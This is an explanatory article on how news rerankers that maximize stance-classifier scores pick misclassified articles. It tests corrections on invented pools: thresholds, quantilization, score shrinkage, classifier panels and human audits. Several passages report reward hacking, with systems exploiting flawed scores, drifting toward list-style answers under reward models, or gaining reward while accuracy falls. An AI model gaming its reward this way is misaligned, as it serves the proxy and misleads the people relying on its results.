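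The classifier in the X trial was about as accurate as trained annotators, but that accuracy was measured on a sample of posts. The extension acted on the posts classified as hostile, and the error rate among those could be higher or lower. Errors also do less harm when a system demotes what it detects. If it mistakes a sarcastic joke for hostility, the joke moves down the feed and one of hundreds of other posts takes its place. A news reranker that mistakes a supportive column for an opposing one shows the column to the reader, often in one of only three slots.

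## Ways to reduce the selection of misclassified articles

Nobody appears to have tested a correction on a news reranker that optimizes stance or framing scores, so the evidence comes from chatbots, advertising, search and games. The invented pools can illustrate how much each correction might help. The 1,000-article pool is for a label quota filled by relevance, and the 10,000-article pool is for a reranker that maximizes a viewpoint score.

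### Stricter thresholds and abstention

The simplest correction is to require a higher probability before an article counts as opposing. In the 1,000-article pool, the classifier correctly labelled 80 articles as opposing and mislabelled another 90. If a stricter threshold lowered its sensitivity from 80 to 50 per cent and raised its specificity from 90 to 98 per cent, it would label 50 articles correctly and 18 incorrectly as opposing. The share of correct opposing labels would rise from 47 to 74 per cent.

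The reranker still fills its places by relevance. With a relevance gap of *d* = 1 between false positives and genuine articles, the cutoff *t* for the ten most relevant satisfies

50 · [1 − Φ(*t* + 0.5)] + 18 · [1 − Φ(*t* − 0.5)] = 10

which gives *t* ≈ 0.92 and about 3.9 genuine articles, compared with 0.9 before. At *d* = 0.5 the number rises from 2.4 to 5.7.

A stricter classifier leaves fewer articles to choose from. If retrieval finds 20 articles and two of them oppose the reader's view, the original classifier misses both 4 per cent of the time, and the stricter one misses both 25 per cent of the time. The site then needs a rule for filling the empty place. It can let the classifier leave doubtful articles unlabelled, and fill the place with an ordinary recommendation or ask an editor. An ordinary recommendation does less harm than showing a column the reader already agrees with under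 the heading "another view".

A threshold on a classifier's probabilities works well only if those probabilities are accurate. *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (2018) states that thresholding the true class probability is optimal for a large family of measures, but that accurate probabilities are harder to learn than accurate labels. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o label texts and then state the probability that each label was right. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy on climate headlines and AllSides articles, but this result covers whole collections, not the articles a reranker would pick from them.

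A very high threshold brings back the problem of extreme scores. If a quota accepted only the ten highest-scoring articles in the larger pool, the reranker would choose mainly among unusual articles, such as misclassified satire and press reviews.

Another option is to make the threshold depend on relevance, since a high relevance score is itself evidence that an article agrees with the reader. If the classifier's probability is well calibrated on the pool, and its score and the relevance score are otherwise unrelated, the corrected odds are

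odds = *p*/(1 − *p*) · exp(−*d* · *r*)

where *r* is relevance measured from the midpoint between the two groups. At *d* = 1, an article with *p* = 0.75 and *r* = 1.5 has only a 40 per cent chance of being genuine. It would need *p* = 0.93 to have a 75 per cent chance. A quota with this rule still favours articles near its boundary, but the boundary now marks a known risk. The site has to estimate *d* first, and a wrong estimate would make the rule too strict or too lenient for the most relevant articles.

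### Less selection pressure

A reranker can select better articles by drawing at random from the high-scoring ones instead of taking the highest. In the 10,000-article pool, the ten highest-scoring articles had an average true viewpoint of 0.82, and about nine of them were misclassified. Ten articles drawn at random from the top 100 averaged 2.05 because only about two of them were misclassified.

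A quantilizer ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q* and draws from those at random. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this name in work the institute announced in *New paper* (2015). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that this method is safer because it picks any option at most 1/*q* times as often as a plain random draw would. With *q* = 1 per cent, a misread press review can appear at most 100 times as often as it would by chance, whereas a maximizer could put it on every list.

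The same property limits the average overestimate. If articles in the pool are overrated by *c* on average, counting the underrated ones as zero, the selected articles are overrated by at most *c*/*q* on average. In the invented pool *c* is about 0.21, so the limit at *q* = 1 per cent is 21, while the actual overestimate is 1.28. The limit is loose because it covers the worst case, in which all the overrating falls on the selected articles. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the improvement from 0.82 to 2.05, which depends on the make-up of this pool.

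Choosing *q* is difficult for the same reason. The average true viewpoint is 2.00 when drawing from the top 200 articles, 2.05 from the top 100, 1.95 from the top 50, and 0.82 when taking the top ten. The average score rises each time the pool narrows, so the site's dashboard would show steady improvement while the lists got worse. Demski and Garrabrant warn that turning up the strength of optimization seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden.

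Carey got mixed results when he trained systems on human play in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. One was a pinball game in which a system could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat the systems that maximized the flawed score in all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, at *q* = 1 per cent in a hopping task, did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory also gives no useful guarantee when the score can badly underrate good options, as a news classifier does whenever it mistakes a calm argument for a neutral report.

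A random draw also lowers the average score when the scores are accurate. Without the misclassified articles, the top ten in the pool would average 3.01, while ten random draws from the top 100 would average only 2.38. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimization as a general safety measure because of its "significant performance cost". On a news site, the selected articles would express milder opposition, which some readers may prefer.

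One variant is to cap the score, so that all articles above a certain level tie. If the reranker breaks the ties at random, it is a quantilizer. If it breaks them by relevance, the cap amounts to a label quota with a high threshold, and relevance will again favour articles that agree with the reader.

Random selection can also reduce the effect of relevance. Ten articles drawn at random from the 50 most relevant with the opposing label include about 2.0 correctly labeled ones at *d* = 1, compared with 0.9 among the ten most relevant. The other eight or so are still misclassified, so this helps less than a stricter threshold.

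### Shrinking scores

High scores tend to overstate, so a site can pull them towards the average. Fan and colleagues do this with a method they call variance-adjusting debiasing. They train the model twice with different random starting points and measure how much its log-odds for the same item differ between the runs. If σ² is that variance and *s*² the variance of the log-odds across all candidates, the shrinkage factor is

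λ = 1 − σ²/*s*²

and the corrected log-odds are λ times the original plus (1 − λ) times the average. For the ordinary articles in the invented pool, σ² = 0.25 and *s*² = 1.25 would give λ = 0.8, the same factor that links their scores to their true viewpoints.

On the Criteo advertising data, the method changed a 3.2 per cent overestimate of clicks in the top 2 per cent of items to a 0.4 per cent underestimate, which is within the margin of error. When added to standard calibration methods, it reduced their overestimates from 1.6–2.3 per cent to 0.9–1.6 per cent. It doubles the computation needed for training but adds none when the system runs.

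The method keeps the articles in the same order, so a reranker that sorts by viewpoint alone shows the same list with less extreme scores. The list changes only if the reranker adds relevance, which then counts for more, or applies a fixed threshold, which fewer articles then pass. The method also measures only errors that vary between training runs. If both runs learn that the dog-meat trade's favourite phrases signal opposition to the ban, they will misread the same press review in the same way, and σ² will not include this error.

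The reported score can also stay far too high. If all the errors in the 10,000-article pool varied between runs, the common factor would be about 0.75. The top ten's average score would fall from 5.57 to 4.2, but their true average is 0.82.

Multiplying scores by a factor changes which articles are selected only if the factor differs between articles. Demski and Garrabrant describe the general solution, a Bayes estimate, which discounts each score by how noisy it is likely to be. A site that could recognize odd articles would multiply their scores by 0.1 and those of ordinary articles by 0.8. Almost no odd articles would then remain in the top ten, and its true average would return to about 3.0.

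A site that cannot recognize misclassified articles but knows roughly how common they are can still use the score. The expected true viewpoint rises with the score until the score reaches about 3.3, where the expected viewpoint is 2.3. It then falls because misclassified articles make up a growing share of those with higher scores. Choosing the ten articles closest to 3.3 would give an average of about 2.3, better than the quantilizer's 2.05. These figures depend on the assumed mix of articles, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can trust such assumptions about options that a search picked because they looked good under those same assumptions.

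### A second classifier

Requiring two classifiers to agree would remove most false positives if the classifiers' mistakes were unrelated. In the 1,000-article pool, a second classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would confirm 64 of the 80 genuine articles and 9 of the 90 false positives. The ten most relevant articles would then include an average of 6.5 genuine ones at *d* = 1. If the second classifier repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 45 false positives would remain, and the top ten would include an average of 1.8 genuine articles.

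Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models substantially agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

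Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

*J*ₑ = *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

Here *J* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In a forecasting test, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Three judges with ρ = 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent judges, and adding more judges at the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1.3. Three people with ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent judges. The correlation for stance labels on news is unknown, but classifiers that rely on the same outlets, party names and tone probably share many errors.

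Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a classification is correct. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. If two classifiers both give the press review a high score, the scores look the same whether the review opposes the ban or both classifiers have misread it. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a human label.

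Panels still help somewhat. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested them on summaries by generating many candidates and keeping the one that reward models scored highest. A larger reward model preferred this winner to an ordinary summary 85.3 per cent of the time when a single model had chosen it, 87.3 per cent when the panel was five models that differed only in the last stage of training, and 90 per cent when it was five models trained from scratch with different random starts. A news site would do best with classifiers that differ as early in their development as possible, or that rely on different evidence, for example one trained against the source.

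Such panels help least with unusual articles. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that models tend to disagree usefully near the decision boundary, but can all make the same confident error on texts far from their training data. In their chatbot training experiments, about half of the answers became lists under three of the five reward models, and also under the five combined, although only about 8 per cent of the human-rated answers were lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit on mathematics problems. With several evaluators the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising. A site that tunes headlines against two classifiers would probably only delay the damage.

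### Human labels on displayed articles

The most direct way to measure the problem is to have people read what the reranker shows. For a simple random sample of *n* displayed articles, the margin of error on the share with correct labels is about

1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

at 95 per cent confidence. When about half the labels are correct, 100 articles give a margin of 10 percentage points, and 385 give 5 points. The sample should follow what readers saw, so an article on many lists should have a larger chance of entering it.

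A site that wants to know whether its reranker concentrates errors also needs to check a sample of articles it did not show. If the error rate is 40 per cent among displayed articles and 25 per cent among the rest, the site needs about 150 articles from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the rate among displayed articles is 50 per cent, 55 from each group are enough. These are small samples for a newsroom, though contested articles need several readers each.

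Machine labels can stretch a human sample. In prediction-powered inference, a model judges every displayed article, people judge a sample, and the sample corrects the model's average:

estimate = (model's average over all) + (human average − model's average in the sample)

Suppose a model classifies 70 per cent of 5,000 displayed articles as opposing the reader's view. Editors read 100 of them and find that 48 do, while the model had classified 66 of those 100 as opposing. The corrected estimate is 70 + (48 − 66) = 52 per cent. This correction works however biased the model is, but a model whose judgements hardly correlate with the editors' adds no precision. The reranker's own label is therefore useless here, because every article in an opposing slot has the same label and the formula returns the editors' 48 per cent.

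*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied a version of this method to precision at the top of a shopping search. Adding machine judgements to 30 human annotations cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about the same as using 48 human annotations alone. In a live system, 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, were enough to rank three variants in the order that a later customer test confirmed. The machine judgements alone could not separate the variants, because they were too high for all three by a similar amount. The human sample must come from the same distribution as the articles under study, so labels from a random draw of the whole pool are not suitable for evaluating a ranked list.

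Gligorić and colleagues reduced the human work further by having people label mostly the texts on which the model was unsure. They weighted each human label by the inverse of its chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. With this method, 500 human labels gave estimates as precise as 650 would otherwise have given for the share of left-leaning articles, and as precise as about 1,000 for a measure of stance in climate headlines. When they used only the model's labels, the 90 per cent intervals contained the true value in 2 per cent of trials on left-leaning articles and in none on climate stance, where the estimate pointed in the wrong direction.

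Sampling articles more often when the classifier is uncertain about them works well for rerankers that fill label quotas, because their errors often lie near the decision boundary. It works less well for rerankers that maximize scores. A press review misclassified with a score of 0.99 would seldom be sampled, and when it was, its large weight would change the estimate sharply.

### Retraining on the errors found

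Once people have labelled displayed articles, the site can add the misclassified ones to the classifier's training data. This targets the errors that reach readers, but it narrows the training data because the added examples come only from displayed articles. Fan and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising, where models train on advertisements that earlier versions selected and must then score many that were never shown.

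Correcting misclassified articles can let others take their place. In the 10,000-article pool, correcting the top ten removes about nine odd articles, but the next ten contain about four more. If the classifier learns only that press reviews are unreliable, satire and debate transcripts remain. Changes to the training method also leave some errors uncorrected. Yuan and colleagues, for example, improved results on unfamiliar targets but not on negated ones.

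Labelling some randomly chosen articles alongside the displayed ones reduces this risk and gives the site the comparison group it needs. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study in which selecting texts that several models disagreed on worked no better for reward models than random choice.

The site has to keep some labels out of training, because a classifier will look more accurate on articles it has learned from. Repeated rounds of labeling also cause a problem, because each round's labels influence which articles the reranker shows next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier labels, though newer versions relax this. Drawing a fresh sample after every retraining is a simple precaution.

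### Corrections for each objective

The table applies the corrections to the two invented pools. For the quota, it shows how many of the ten displayed articles are genuine opposing articles at *d* = 1. For score maximization, it shows the average true viewpoint of the ten. The quota requires both classifiers to assign the label, and score maximization averages their scores. "Half shared" means that the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false positives, or that the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

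| Correction | Quota filled by relevance: genuine articles in ten | Score maximization: average true viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Stricter threshold | 3.9 | 0.82 |
| Random draw from the top 50 (quota) or top 100 (score) | 2.0 | 2.05 |
| Same shrinkage for every article | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Second classifier, errors half shared | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Second classifier, independent errors | 6.5 | 1.8 |

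Among the corrections that need no second classifier, a stricter threshold helps most when a reranker fills a quota. It doesn't help a reranker that maximizes the score, because that reranker never chooses articles near the threshold. Random draws help it more. A reranker that adds a viewpoint score to relevance may need both a minimum probability, to keep out doubtful articles, and a cap, so that a score of 0.999 counts no more than one of 0.95.

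Checking articles by hand works for either objective, and the other corrections reduce the number an editor has to read. Under the original quota at *d* = 1, an editor who wants three genuine opposing articles would have to read about 23 from the top of the relevance ranking. With the stricter threshold, about eight would be enough. Under score maximization, the editor would find three ordinary articles among the top 14, with an average true viewpoint of about 3.3.
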